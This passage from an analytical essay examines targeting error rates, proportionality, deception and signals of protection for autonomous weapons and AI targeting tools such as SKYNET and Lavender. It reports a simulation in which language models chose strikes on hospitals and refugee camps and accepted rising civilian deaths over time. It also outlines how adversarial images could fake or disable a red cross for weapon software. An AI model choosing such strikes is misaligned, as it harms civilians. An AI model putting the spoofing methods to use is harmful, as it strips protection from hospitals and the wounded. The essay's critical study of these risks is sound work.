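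Of the 500 highest-ranked phones, 21 were already under surveillance, against fewer than one expected by chance. The NSA took this as a sign that it was on the right track, and the software was clearly much better than guessing. The owners of the other 479 phones may or may not have been couriers. Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-ranked apparently belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. A reporter who visits conflict areas may travel much as a courier does, so more months of the same data would not necessarily have corrected the error. SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* recounts that the slides labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied "absolutely".

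The error rates are uncertain. With only seven couriers, a miss rate of 50 per cent means three or four missed phones. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* reports that Patrick Ball, a statistician who studies human rights abuses, called the training data insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. The article is sceptical of the claim in its title, and quotes a security researcher who thought the software probably only advised human analysts. The slides don't connect any particular score to a particular strike, and the NSA did not comment to Nextgov on how it used SKYNET. In a related lawsuit, the U.S. government invoked state secrets and the judge dismissed the case.

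### Lavender and the meaning of 10 per cent

Lavender is software that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, describes a program that gave most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, the program marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

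Some commentators have treated Lavender's 10 per cent error rate as a false-positive rate, meaning the share of civilians wrongly flagged. In *When AI kills*, Barmettler (2024) argues that if only 1 per cent of the people in an area are legitimate targets, a 10 per cent error rate means that the vast majority of those flagged are civilians. That would be correct if Lavender wrongly flagged 10 per cent of civilians, and only about 8 per cent of the people it flagged would then be legitimate targets.

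According to +972 Magazine, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had already selected and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. Ynetnews also traces the figure to a random sample of the program's predictions. The 10 per cent error rate is therefore a share of the people flagged, and the 90 per cent is an estimate of precision. That estimate already reflects the base rate in Gaza, so anyone who applies Bayes' rule to it counts the base rate twice.

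The other reported numbers confirm this. If Lavender had wrongly flagged 10 per cent of some 2.3 million people, it would have marked about 230,000 civilians, over six times the 37,000 people it reportedly marked in total. If 10 per cent of those 37,000 were marked wrongly, that would be 3,700 people, or about 0.16 per cent of the population. This is close to SKYNET's 0.18 per cent, but Lavender's precision would be far higher, because Gaza had tens of thousands of militants among 2.3 million people, while SKYNET was used to look for a few couriers among 55 million phones.

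Correcting the mistake does not make the figure reassuring. It would still mean thousands of people wrongly marked for attack, and there are several reasons to think that the true share was higher:

- The sample measured affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than being a lawful target. One source said that the training data included civil defence workers.
- Officers sometimes lowered the threshold when they ran short of targets, and the program then marked more police and civil defence workers. Precision at the new threshold was probably lower than in the sample.
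- The army had to find each person as well as classify them. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, treats these as separate stages, each with its own risk of error. If 90 per cent of those marked were militants and 90 per cent of the phones used to locate them were still with their owners, only about 81 per cent of strikes would be aimed at a militant.

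According to +972 Magazine, Lavender tended to wrongly flag militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Checking such a person's phone records again would probably repeat the mistake.

The Israeli military disputes much of this account. The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether somebody is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and said that analysts must independently verify each target. That statement is hard to reconcile with a 2023 presentation, described in Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), in which an Israeli intelligence officer explained a machine-learning tool for "finding new terrorists". Human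 Rights Watch believes that the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. But outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems, as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions. The 10 per cent figure comes from anonymous officers, and the military has not published the sample behind it.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, states that Lavender is not one, because people separately decide on and carry out each attack. SIPRI (2025) notes that a false identification by such software causes harm only through the people who use its output. How much protection this gives depends on what those people do. One officer told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, checking only that the target was a man. This check would not catch any men whom the software had wrongly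 marked, only women.

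## Proportionality and the bystanders a weapon must count

A weapon that never mistakes one person for another can still kill bystanders, because an explosion harms whoever is near the target. Whether those deaths are lawful depends on proportionality, so the attacker must also know who else is there and how much the target matters.

### Measuring harm and valuing it

An attacker who applies the rule has to:

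1. estimate who and what will be within reach of the weapon's effects when it strikes
2. predict how many of those people the strike will kill or injure, and what it will damage
3. estimate the concrete and direct military advantage
4. judge whether the harm would be excessive compared with that advantage

Estimating who is there and what will happen to them requires measurement, or at least forecasts that an investigator could later check by counting the dead. Assessing the military advantage also requires factual forecasts, such as whether losing a bridge would delay an enemy battalion by two days, but the value of that delay depends on what the commander is trying to achieve. Whether the harm is excessive is entirely a value judgment, and two reasonable commanders with the same figures could disagree about it.

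Suppose a strike on a tank would probably kill two people in the house next door. Many commanders would accept that harm if the tank were about to fire on a river crossing where hundreds of soldiers are exposed, but few would if it had broken down behind a front that collapsed the day before. The drone's image could be identical in both cases. The ICRC notes that the advantage of destroying identical objects changes with the wider military situation. A target profile can include a tank's shape, but not the military advantage of destroying it at a given moment.

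In the ICRC's view, an attacker's estimate of civilian harm must also include indirect effects, however distant or delayed, if they are reasonably foreseeable. If a strike cuts the power to a hospital, for example, the estimate must include the patients who die as a result, even though the weapon's sensors could not have detected them.

### How American planners estimate the harm

American forces use a standard method called collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an official instruction, requires commanders to use it when they evaluate proportionality. They must also keep a list of places that forces should not strike, such as hospitals and religious sites. A revised instruction followed in July 2024. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) describes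 the five-day course that teaches analysts the method. Military schools in France, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands use the same course material.

The method relies on the collateral effects radius, the distance from the aim point within which a particular weapon may harm people or objects that the attacker does not mean to hit. Specialists publish tables of these radii. The analyst starts with a wide circle around the target and looks for civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the analysis can end. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, which considers the weapon and how it will be used in more detail and usually allows a smaller circle. *Targeting* (Van Hoofstat, 2018), a set of teaching slides, illustrates this with simplified distances.

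| Level | Name in the American syllabus | Radius in Van Hoofstat's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial analysis | 500 m |
| 2 | General analysis | 200 m |
| 3 | Weaponeering analysis (matching the munition to the target) | 100 m |
| 4 | Refined analysis | 20 m |
| 5 | Casualty analysis | none: the analyst estimates casualties |

At level 5, the analyst combines tables of population density with factors for the type of weapon. In outline:

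expected casualties = area affected × people per unit of area × share of them likely to become casualties

Suppose a bomb would affect 1,000 square metres of an office building that holds five people per 100 square metres by day, and that half of those affected would be killed or injured. The daytime estimate is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 25 casualties. If only a few guards and cleaners stay at night, the estimate might fall to one. Van Hoofstat's slides include a similar example, an invented headquarters with an estimate of "D:250, N:12", presumably for day and night, and the conclusion "Night time attack only".

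Planners can make this calculation without seeing anyone in the building, so they can allow for people no sensor would detect. But the tables give averages, and a building may be hosting a wedding or sheltering families from the next street. The U.S. Department of Defense says the process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method using analysis of weapons and strikes, according to Defense Daily, a trade publication. Another Defense Daily article raises the possibility that the estimates are systematically too high in some cases and too low in others, which recalibration could correct. No formula helps if the information about a building is out of date, a danger now widely known because of press reports about the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

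American practice treats finding the target and counting the bystanders as separate jobs. Under the 2015 revision of the instruction, the analyst who estimates collateral damage is not primarily responsible for identifying the target. An autonomous weapon used near civilians would have to do both jobs, unless its user could count the bystanders before launch.

The user can estimate the civilian harm from a strike on a known building at a known hour. The calculation is simple enough for software, and American analysts already have programs for it. The user of an autonomous weapon, however, may not know where or when it will strike. The user could assume the most crowded place and hour in the whole area, but in a town that would rule out most attacks. Alternatively, the weapon could carry tables of population density and look up its own position and the time of day before each strike. That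 seems feasible for buildings, but the tables would not cover people who are only passing through, such as those in a bus queue or a column of refugees, so the weapon itself would also have to count the people around the target.

### People the sensor does not see

Suppose a sensor has a 95 per cent chance of detecting each person, and there are 20 bystanders. If the errors are independent, the chance of detecting all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so the sensor misses at least one person about 64 per cent of the time. If it detects tanks equally well, it misses a lone tank only 5 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting all 20 people, it would need about a 99.7 per cent chance of detecting each one.

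Counting is often easier than this sum suggests, because proportionality does not require an exact count. The sensor misses one person in 20 on average, and a strike that would be excessive with 20 people nearby would nearly always be excessive with 19. A designer can also correct for the average error by dividing the count by 0.95. If the weapon must hold fire whenever it detects a civilian, a crowd of 20 is easier to protect than one person, because the weapon would fire only if the sensor missed everyone.

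The assumption that the sensor's errors are independent is more troubling. People sheltering in the same cellar are under the same ceiling, so the sensor will probably miss all of them or none. The table compares independent errors with the extreme case in which the sensor either detects all 20 people or misses all 20.

| 20 bystanders, each detected with 95% probability | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
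|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing at least one | 64% | 5% |
| Chance of missing all 20 | practically zero | 5% |
| Average number missed | 1 | 1 |

The sensor now misses somebody far less often, but when it does, it misses everyone, and a full house looks empty. This is much worse for a judgement of proportionality than miscounting by one person. Brick blocks the view of both ordinary and thermal cameras, so the true probability of detecting people in a cellar may be close to zero.

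Tanks can hide too, but if a weapon fails to detect a tank in a barn, it has nothing to attack and nobody nearby is in danger from it. If the tank is in the open and a family is in the barn, a weapon that fails to detect the family can strike without taking them into account. Sparing bystanders is harder than hitting the target in this respect, because it depends on detecting people whose presence doesn't affect whether the weapon can find the target.

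People may also arrive after the last count. If people walk into the danger area at random, one every ten minutes on average, the chance that at least one arrives is about 10 per cent within a minute of the count and 95 per cent within half an hour. A count made before launch is therefore soon out of date. An autonomous weapon with a camera has an advantage over an artillery shell because it can keep looking until moments before impact. This helps only if the weapon can recognise a newcomer as a reason to stop and can still turn away to somewhere harmless.

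Walls and passers-by also complicate strikes with remotely piloted weapons, but their operators can watch a building for days or postpone the strike. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. The rules may require the attacker to use the other weapon if it is slow enough for a person to stop in time, or if it would let the attacker choose a building in advance and warn the people inside.

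The most effective way to make checking for bystanders easier is to use a smaller warhead. The area the weapon has to check grows with the square of the radius within which the explosion could harm people, so reducing that radius from 100 metres to 5 shrinks the area by a factor of 400. Autonomous drones often carry small charges, which is an advantage, but only if the charge explodes where the attacker intended.

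### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times published its investigation of the strike in August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarise the findings.

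The drone was a Molniya, a cheap model with wings, flying in a group of about six. Ukrainian investigators concluded that nobody was controlling it. None of the drones was transmitting radio signals, and the wreckage they examined had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. It also contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small civilian computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The unencrypted data on them included images of the terrain, which a drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of object the software was trained to recognise.

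According to these experts, a person programmed the drone to fly to a particular filling station. On the final approach, the software was to pick out a propane tank and steer into it. The Insider reports that before the drone got that far, it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded nearby. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news report, states that the drone crashed into a wall and its wreckage then killed the three people.

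Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. But nearly all the evidence comes from the Ukrainian side. Nvidia confirmed that photographs of recovered modules showed its product, but that proves only that the drones carried a capable computer. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and its article does not show wreckage from the one that killed the three civilians. According to Tu.no, the software analysis came from drones that had failed to explode, so investigators probably inferred some of what they believe about the fatal drone from similar ones.

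If the account is right, the drone killed people by hitting an obstacle near them, which is a failure of navigation. Nothing in these reports suggests that the software mistook the victims for propane tanks, so the deaths were not false positives in the usual sense. Better recognition of tanks would not have saved them, and it might have made matters worse, because a drone that reached its target would have set off a second explosion at a filling station where people were refuelling.

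Human choices also mattered more than the word "autonomous" suggests. A person chose the filling station, and the software chose only which object there to hit. None of the three reports mentions any military use of the station. If it had none, the attack was unlawful whichever tank the software picked, and the question of proportionality did not arise. If it did supply the army, the planners still had to estimate how many customers and passers-by would be there. The reports describe software that recognised propane tanks but mention none that checked for people.

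The missing radio link removed one safeguard, an operator who might have seen people near the station on video and steered the drone away. Article 57 requires this once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive, but the operator might not have done it. One strike cannot show how often such drones kill bystanders, or whether remotely piloted ones kill fewer.

### How much harm is too much

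A commander could try to settle the valuation in advance by giving the weapon a maximum number of expected civilian deaths. American forces have used a similar figure, the non-combatant casualty value. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports that a strike expected to kill more civilians than this value needed approval from a senior official, possibly the secretary of defense or the president. The reported value was 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and 35 in Afghanistan in 2008. A strike below the value could still be disproportionate, because the value only determined who had to approve it. In Defense Daily, Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch called such figures "critical" because they force a discussion of which civilian casualties are acceptable.

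Software could easily compare an estimate of civilian deaths with a limit, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor" that would block strikes on such grounds. Choosing the limit is harder, because two civilian deaths per tank may be defensible when the tank threatens a river crossing but not an hour later. The commander could set a separate limit for each type of target and let it expire quickly, which would work best for a short attack with a narrow purpose.

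When an attack involves several strikes, it is also unclear what advantage the commander should weigh. Some states, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that an attacker may consider the advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC partly accepts this. If an attacker sends autonomous weapons against several radars to disable one air-defence system, the assessment of each strike may include its contribution to disabling the system. If the strikes are unconnected, the attacker must justify the harm from each one separately. A weapon that roams an area looking for any enemy vehicle is closer to the second case, so a single limit on total harm for the whole mission would be too permissive.

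Language models can read a description of a military situation and weigh the options, so they might seem suited to judging proportionality. Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested how three of them behaved in a simulated air war. In each simulation, a single model played six unnamed countries over 14 turns. Each country took three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five of the strikes were on military targets, five on civilian ones such as a hospital or refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" ones such as a bridge or power station. (The law has no dual-use category. These targets are lawful if they meet the test in Article 52, but striking them usually requires a careful judgement of proportionality.) Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, set in three regions.

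| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one civilian target struck | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

In each simulation, six countries took three actions per turn for 14 turns, making 252 choices in total. Even LLaMA-3.1 therefore chose a civilian target only about 1.4 per cent of the time, and Gemini-2.5 less than 0.4 per cent. But because there were so many choices, most of LLaMA-3.1's simulations included at least one such strike. Errors add up in the same way for a weapon that examines thousands of people, even if its error rate is small.

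To measure tolerance for harm, Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a fixed number of expected deaths, based on three past attacks on that type of target. The numbers ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. As the simulated war went on, the models chose targets where more civilians were expected to die, with the average rising from 16.5 per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

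These were not recognition errors, because the target was explicitly listed as a hospital or a refugee camp. The result is therefore relevant to proportionality, which requires a value judgment even with perfect information. But it is weak evidence about real weapons. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and Drinkall did not test any human players for comparison. The models are also no longer current. Finally, Drinkall did not ask a model to judge whether a particular strike was excessive, as an autonomous weapon would need to do.

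### Wood's command centre

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood describes an enemy command centre in a city. Besides soldiers, five to ten civilians usually work inside, such as cleaners and secretaries, and a few dozen more work in an office building next door. For the sake of argument, Wood assumes that the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker can use either of two weapons:

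- a guided bomb that will destroy the building and kill everyone in it, with a small risk to the office next door
- a small autonomous drone with a gun, which recognises combat dress very reliably and weapons less reliably

Wood expects the drone to kill all the soldiers, but also to shoot three to five civilians, because it may mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The attacker knows this beforehand. Wood concludes that using the drone is lawful, and normally compulsory if the bomb is the only alternative, because of the duty to minimise civilian harm. An exception might apply if the army needed to save the drone for another mission.

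The bomb's victims are bystanders, but the drone selects the cleaner and shoots her, which makes her a false positive. The obvious objection is that the drone attack violates distinction. Wood replies that distinction applies to attacks, not to weapons, and that the attacker directs both weapons at the command centre with the same intention. A bomb cannot distinguish a cleaner from a colonel at all, so an objection to the drone's errors in identifying people should apply even more strongly to the bomb. Wood adds that a machine is not an agent, so it cannot "attack" anyone in the legal sense. On this view, the only attack is the human decision to launch, and the mistakes that follow are foreseen incidental harm, which proportionality permits within limits.

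The ICRC, by contrast, views each strike as a separate attack. On that view, shooting the cleaner is an attack on a civilian, and a user who expects three to five such strikes cannot ensure that every strike will be lawful. Lawyers disagree about what counts as an attack, so the treaty's text does not clearly settle the dispute between Wood and the ICRC.

Wood's argument about agency doesn't settle the matter either. If the drone cannot act, its shots must be the commander's acts, and one of those acts is shooting a cleaner whom the weapon has singled out. The comparison with the bomb is also less exact than it seems, because the drone attacks the people in the building one at a time rather than the building itself. Each person's status therefore matters in a way that it does not for the bomb.

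But a strict reading of the ICRC's view could forbid a drone that kills three to five civilians while allowing a bomb that kills up to ten. The people in the building would surely prefer the drone. Wood notes that some scholars and the International Criminal Court would say the bomb also breaches distinction, because the attacker is certain that civilians will die. That view would remove the inconsistency, but Wood rejects it because it would reward an enemy for placing headquarters among civilians.

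A raid by soldiers suggests a position between these two. An experienced commander who sends troops into the building knows that they may shoot a civilian by mistake. Few lawyers would call the order unlawful for that reason alone if the soldiers do everything feasible to verify their targets and hold fire when in doubt. Foreseeing some mistakes is therefore not enough to make an attack unlawful, and it matters more whether the attacker could feasibly have prevented them.

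In Wood's example, the attacker could avoid the expected mistakes, which come from the drone's attempts to recognise weapons. The drone finds every soldier by combat dress, so if the user switched off weapon recognition and let it shoot only people in combat dress, it would still kill all the soldiers but spare the cleaner with the mop. The duty to take feasible precautions would seem to require that setting. If Wood changed the example so that some of the soldiers wore civilian clothes, the dilemma would return, but the presumption that a person of doubtful status is a civilian would also apply.

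Wood's reasoning also depends on the command centre being a single, compact military objective. It does not apply to a town district where a weapon would hit 90 fighters and 99 civilians, because a whole district is not a specific military objective that the attacker can claim to be aiming at.

The choice between the two views affects how reliably a weapon must spare civilians. If the expected mistakes are incidental harm, the acceptable number depends on the target's value, and a commander could lower the weapon's threshold for an especially important headquarters. If each mistake is an attack on a civilian, no military advantage can justify planning for it, and the weapon's false-positive rate has to be close to zero.

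## How deception affects the two tasks

Most of the errors described so far are accidents, such as when a harvester looks like a tank or a cleaner is holding a mop. But soldiers also cause errors on purpose, and once they know what an autonomous weapon looks for, they can change their appearance.

### Four kinds of deception

| Deception | Example | Who gains | Who bears the cost | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
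| A target is hidden | A net over a tank | The tank's crew | The attacker, who misses a target | Permitted as a ruse |
| A decoy looks like a target | An inflatable tank | The army that placed it | The attacker, who wastes a munition | Permitted as a ruse |
| A target looks protected | A soldier who pretends to surrender | The soldier | The attacker, and later people who really are protected | Forbidden as perfidy if the aim is to kill, injure or capture an enemy |
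| A protected person or object looks like a target | A dummy gun fixed to a farmer's truck | Anyone who wants the farmer dead or the attacker blamed | The farmer | No rule of its own, but probably forbidden |

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means falsely inviting trust in legal protection, such as by pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. Article 38 forbids improper use of the red cross and other protective emblems, whatever the purpose.

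The treaty has no name for making a protected person look like a target. Article 51 forbids using the presence or movements of civilians to favour military operations, a rule that would probably cover an army that put a dummy gun on a farmer's truck to draw enemy fire. An attacker may also receive false information about bystanders. In Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research imagines a reconnaissance drone that reports hardly any civilians in an area because of bad or falsified data. Soldiers who rely on the report may have no time to check it.

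The direct effect of deception is mainly to make targets harder to hit. Armies have good reason to hide their tanks, build decoys and disguise their soldiers, whereas few people gain from making a school bus look like a tank, and civilians do not usually try to fool the weapon. But the overall effect on the two tasks also depends on how the attacker responds to being fooled.

### Decoys, camouflage and disguise

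If a weapon cannot tell decoys from tanks, the attacker needs more munitions for each tank:

munitions per tank = 1 ÷ (1 − share of decoys)

When half of the apparent tanks are decoys, an attacker that can't tell them apart fires an average of two munitions for each real tank it hits. When four-fifths are decoys, it fires five. The attacker can respond by buying cheaper munitions or adding another sensor. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) describes the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that finds its own targets by shape, material and temperature, and attacks only if at least two of the three fit. An inflatable tank with the right outline would therefore also need the right temperature or material to draw an attack.

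A decoy tank does civilians no harm if it stands in an empty field, but in a village square it may draw a strike that kills people nearby. That strike could even be lawful, because proportionality depends on the military advantage the attacker expected, and the attacker expected to destroy a real tank.

Camouflage can also endanger civilians indirectly. An attacker who keeps missing army trucks hidden under tarpaulins may lower the weapon's threshold for classifying a vehicle as a target, and the weapon will then strike more farm trucks.

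Disguise as a civilian is worse, because attackers naturally stop trusting the signs of civilian status. Onishi (2023), in *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses*, explains that the ban on perfidy exists to prevent this. If soldiers suffer for respecting the law's protections, they become wary of respecting them. The Lieber Code of 1863, one of the first attempts to codify the laws of war, even accepted this result, stating that deceiving the enemy with flags of protection "may be good cause for refusing to respect such flags".

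Modern law is stricter. Under Article 51(8), one side's violations, such as hiding its fighters among farmers, do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. Article 20 also forbids reprisals against the wounded and medical personnel.

Better recognition of uniforms could lead more soldiers to dress as civilians, which would make real civilians harder to spare. Soldiers have legal reasons to be identifiable. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) explains that a captor may not prosecute prisoners of war for killing enemies in accordance with the laws of war. A fighter who does not even carry arms openly during an attack can forfeit that status under Article 44. But if drones can pick out every uniform in an area and miss most people without one, a soldier may decide that risking a trial is safer than wearing a uniform.

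### When false surrenders become common

Suppose a weapon always notices when soldiers raise their hands, and then looks for signs of whether they mean it, such as whether they have thrown their rifles away or only laid them at their feet. It sorts the signals into three groups:

| Group | Share of genuine surrenders | Share of false surrenders |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 60% | 10% |
| Doubtful | 30% | 30% |
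| Suspicious | 10% | 60% |

The commander has lost soldiers to false surrenders, so he or she lets the weapon spare a group only if at least 90 per cent of the group's surrender signals are genuine. The next table shows what happens to 1,000 soldiers who raise their hands.

| False signals | Groups the weapon attacks | Genuine surrenders struck | False surrenders struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 0 of 990 | 0 of 10 |
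| 5% | Suspicious | 95 of 950 | 30 of 50 |
| 20% | Suspicious and doubtful | 320 of 800 | 180 of 200 |
| 50% | All | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |

When 5 per cent of the signals are false, the suspicious group contains 95 genuine surrenders and 30 false ones. Only 76 per cent are genuine, so the weapon attacks the whole group and kills about three soldiers who are genuinely surrendering for every impostor. When half of the signals are false, even the convincing group falls below 90 per cent genuine, and nobody can surrender. The software is equally good in every row, and only the share of false signals changes. Most of the soldiers attacked in the second and third cases are genuinely surrendering.

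The commander's rule would be unlawful, because Article 41 protects each soldier who clearly surrenders, however many others are only pretending to. But frequent deception makes it easier to argue that raised hands are no longer a clear sign of surrender. Similarly, when more of the people in civilian clothes are fighters, it becomes easier to argue that the clothes are no longer a clear sign of a civilian.

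An autonomous weapon should be able to accept a doubtful surrender more readily than a soldier can, because a soldier who accepts a false one may be shot, whereas a drone's owner may lose only the drone. The drone could also circle and watch what the surrendering soldier does next, as Ukrainian drone operators have done. But small drones can fly for only up to 45 minutes, according to Hinck and colleagues, and an impostor whom the drone spares may go on to kill soldiers elsewhere.

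The ban on perfidy may also protect machines less than it protects people. Article 37 describes leading an adversary "to believe" that he must grant protection, and a drone has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. If a soldier raises his hands so that a drone turns away, and then shoots it down, he has not killed, injured or captured anyone. Onishi concludes that perfidious deception without one of those aims appears to be lawful under the article, partly because its drafters wanted to let soldiers save their own lives by playing dead. Other rules may still apply, such as the customary duty to conduct non-hostile communications in good faith, and the ordinary ban on perfidy applies if the soldier meant to ambush the troops sent to collect him. But the law seems to deter deception less when it harms only the drone, although such deception could damage trust in later surrenders just as much.

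### Images that fool software but not people

A disguise normally has to fool a person, but an adversarial example is an input altered to make software misread it, often in a way that people do not notice. A neural network calculates its score from all the pixels in an image. Changing one pixel by an amount too small to see may move the score only slightly, but thousands of such changes that each move the score in the same direction can take it across the threshold. Random noise is much less likely to do this because its effects mostly cancel out.

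The technique can be used to fake a protective emblem or to disable a real one. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, discuss a red cross that a weapon's software would recognise but people could not see. It would protect a military vehicle and leave no obvious evidence of the crime in a photograph. They also consider marking a hospital's real red cross in a way that looks like weathering but prevents software from recognising it. The hospital's staff would not know that their emblem had stopped working.

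Galliott and Scholz recount a dispute from 2017 and 2018 over how easily physical objects can be altered to fool image-recognition software. Eykholt and colleagues put markings that resembled wear and tear on stop signs, and a neural network classed every one as a 45-mile-an-hour speed-limit sign. Lu and colleagues replied that software which first detects a sign and then classifies it still recognised the altered signs every time. The original experiment had skipped detection, because people cropped the pictures around the sign before the network classified them. Galliott and Scholz side with Lu and colleagues. They find it hard to imagine markings that would defeat a detector at every angle, distance and level of light, though they call for more research.

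The reply's title claimed only that such signs did not "currently" fool standard detectors. Popular Science describes a later experiment in which researchers put tape on a 35-mile-an-hour sign and got a Tesla in self-driving mode to accelerate to 85. The tape fooled a complete driving system, not just a classifier working on cropped pictures. In another experiment, a paper label with the word "iPod" made software identify an apple as an iPod. None of these tests involved a weapon, and recognition software has changed a great deal since. The tests show that physical changes to objects can fool software, but not how often this would work against a moving drone.

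Hinck and colleagues propose defending a network by training it on manipulated images from a second network, so that it learns to resist them. This should help most against the kinds of manipulation that the second network produces. Galliott and Scholz want governments to share images and code openly, so that researchers everywhere can find and fix weaknesses. But an enemy could study the same code and look for a weakness that nobody has fixed.

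Soldiers can also deceive the software without altering any images. Hinck and colleagues point out that an army could work out which posture or way of moving the software associates with protected people, and train its soldiers to imitate it. If the software has learned that wounded men crawl in a certain way, soldiers can crawl that way towards the enemy. A more accurate model of how wounded people move would not stop them, and once the side using the weapon stops trusting the model, people who really are wounded also lose their protection.

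### Signs that a machine can read

Protected people could try to make themselves easier for machines to recognise, an idea that long predates modern AI. An annex to Additional Protocol I recommends painting the red part of a red cross over black primer so that infrared instruments can identify it more easily. It also provides for flashing blue lights, radio messages, radar transponders and underwater sound signals for medical transports.

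Ordinary emblems are still easy to miss. Hinck and colleagues show photographs of two British armoured vehicles of the same model, one used by engineers and the other by medics. Only small painted emblems set them apart. A weapon that relies on heat or a blurred camera image might be unable to distinguish the two.

The team therefore proposes an emblem that several kinds of sensor can detect. For a hospital, it would work as follows:

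1. The hospital constantly transmits a radar signal containing its position and a secure code.
2. An approaching weapon compares that position with its own, and asks a database whether the hospital is registered there and the code is authentic.
3. If so, the weapon sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital. When the tag answers, the weapon abandons the attack.

Because the signals travel at the speed of light, the hospital might have up to 30 seconds' warning of an approaching missile. But the second step requires a link to a database, which drones like those in the Zaporizhzhia attack apparently lacked. An enemy could also jam the hospital's signal so that the weapon doesn't detect the hospital.

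The proposal works less well for anything that moves. An ambulance has no fixed position to look up in a database, and a medic on foot cannot carry a radar transmitter. For people, Hinck and colleagues suggest putting an electronic tag on every handheld weapon in the world and treating anyone without a tag as protected. Fighters would then carry the equipment instead of civilians, but every soldier would have a reason to remove the tag. The law also allows medics to carry light weapons for self-defence, so a tagged pistol would make a medic look like a fighter. A soldier who had just dropped a tagged rifle to surrender could look like one too, because he would still be standing next to it. The team suggests that software could learn to recognise the movements of surrendering soldiers from the tag data, but the tags were supposed to avoid that kind of recognition problem.

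A surrender beacon would be simpler than spotting hands in a blurred image. A surrendering soldier would switch on a small transmitter, and weapons would detect its signal. Galliott and Scholz mention beacons among the signs of protected status that should keep their proposed weapons from striking. However, a soldier knocked unconscious could not switch one on, and armies may hesitate to give their troops a device for surrendering. Anyone who captured a supply of beacons could also use them to stop an attack.

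The Red Cross is developing a digital emblem for a different purpose, which is to identify the computer systems of hospitals and humanitarian organisations so that military hackers know to leave them alone (D'Cunha and Vignati, two ICRC advisers, *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, 2026). *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (Burkhalter, 2026) reports that the ICRC unveiled a prototype in July 2026, and *Le CICR teste son emblème destiné à signaler les infrastructures numériques à épargner* (ICTjournal, 2026) describes a phase of testing and standardisation. A technical report from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, titled *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*, is not due until January 2028.

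*Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for internet engineers, currently requires each emblem to identify what it marks by an internet domain name. A wounded soldier doesn't have a domain name as a server does, so the emblem would not protect the soldier from a drone. Later standards could extend it to physical objects.

The draft is still useful for thinking about weapons because it sets out what would persuade an attacker to heed a signal. Attackers must be confident that their targets cannot fake protection and that checking for an emblem does not warn the target of an attack. Hinck and colleagues' design fails the second condition because the weapon reveals its presence when it queries the tag. They see the warning as a chance to evacuate patients. An attacker would worry that fighters posing as a hospital could use the warning to shoot the weapon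 down.

### Who may send the signal

Anyone can raise a white cloth, which makes it useful to people who need protection but also easy to abuse. A signal that requires special equipment and a secret code is harder to fake, but most civilians will never have the equipment or the code.

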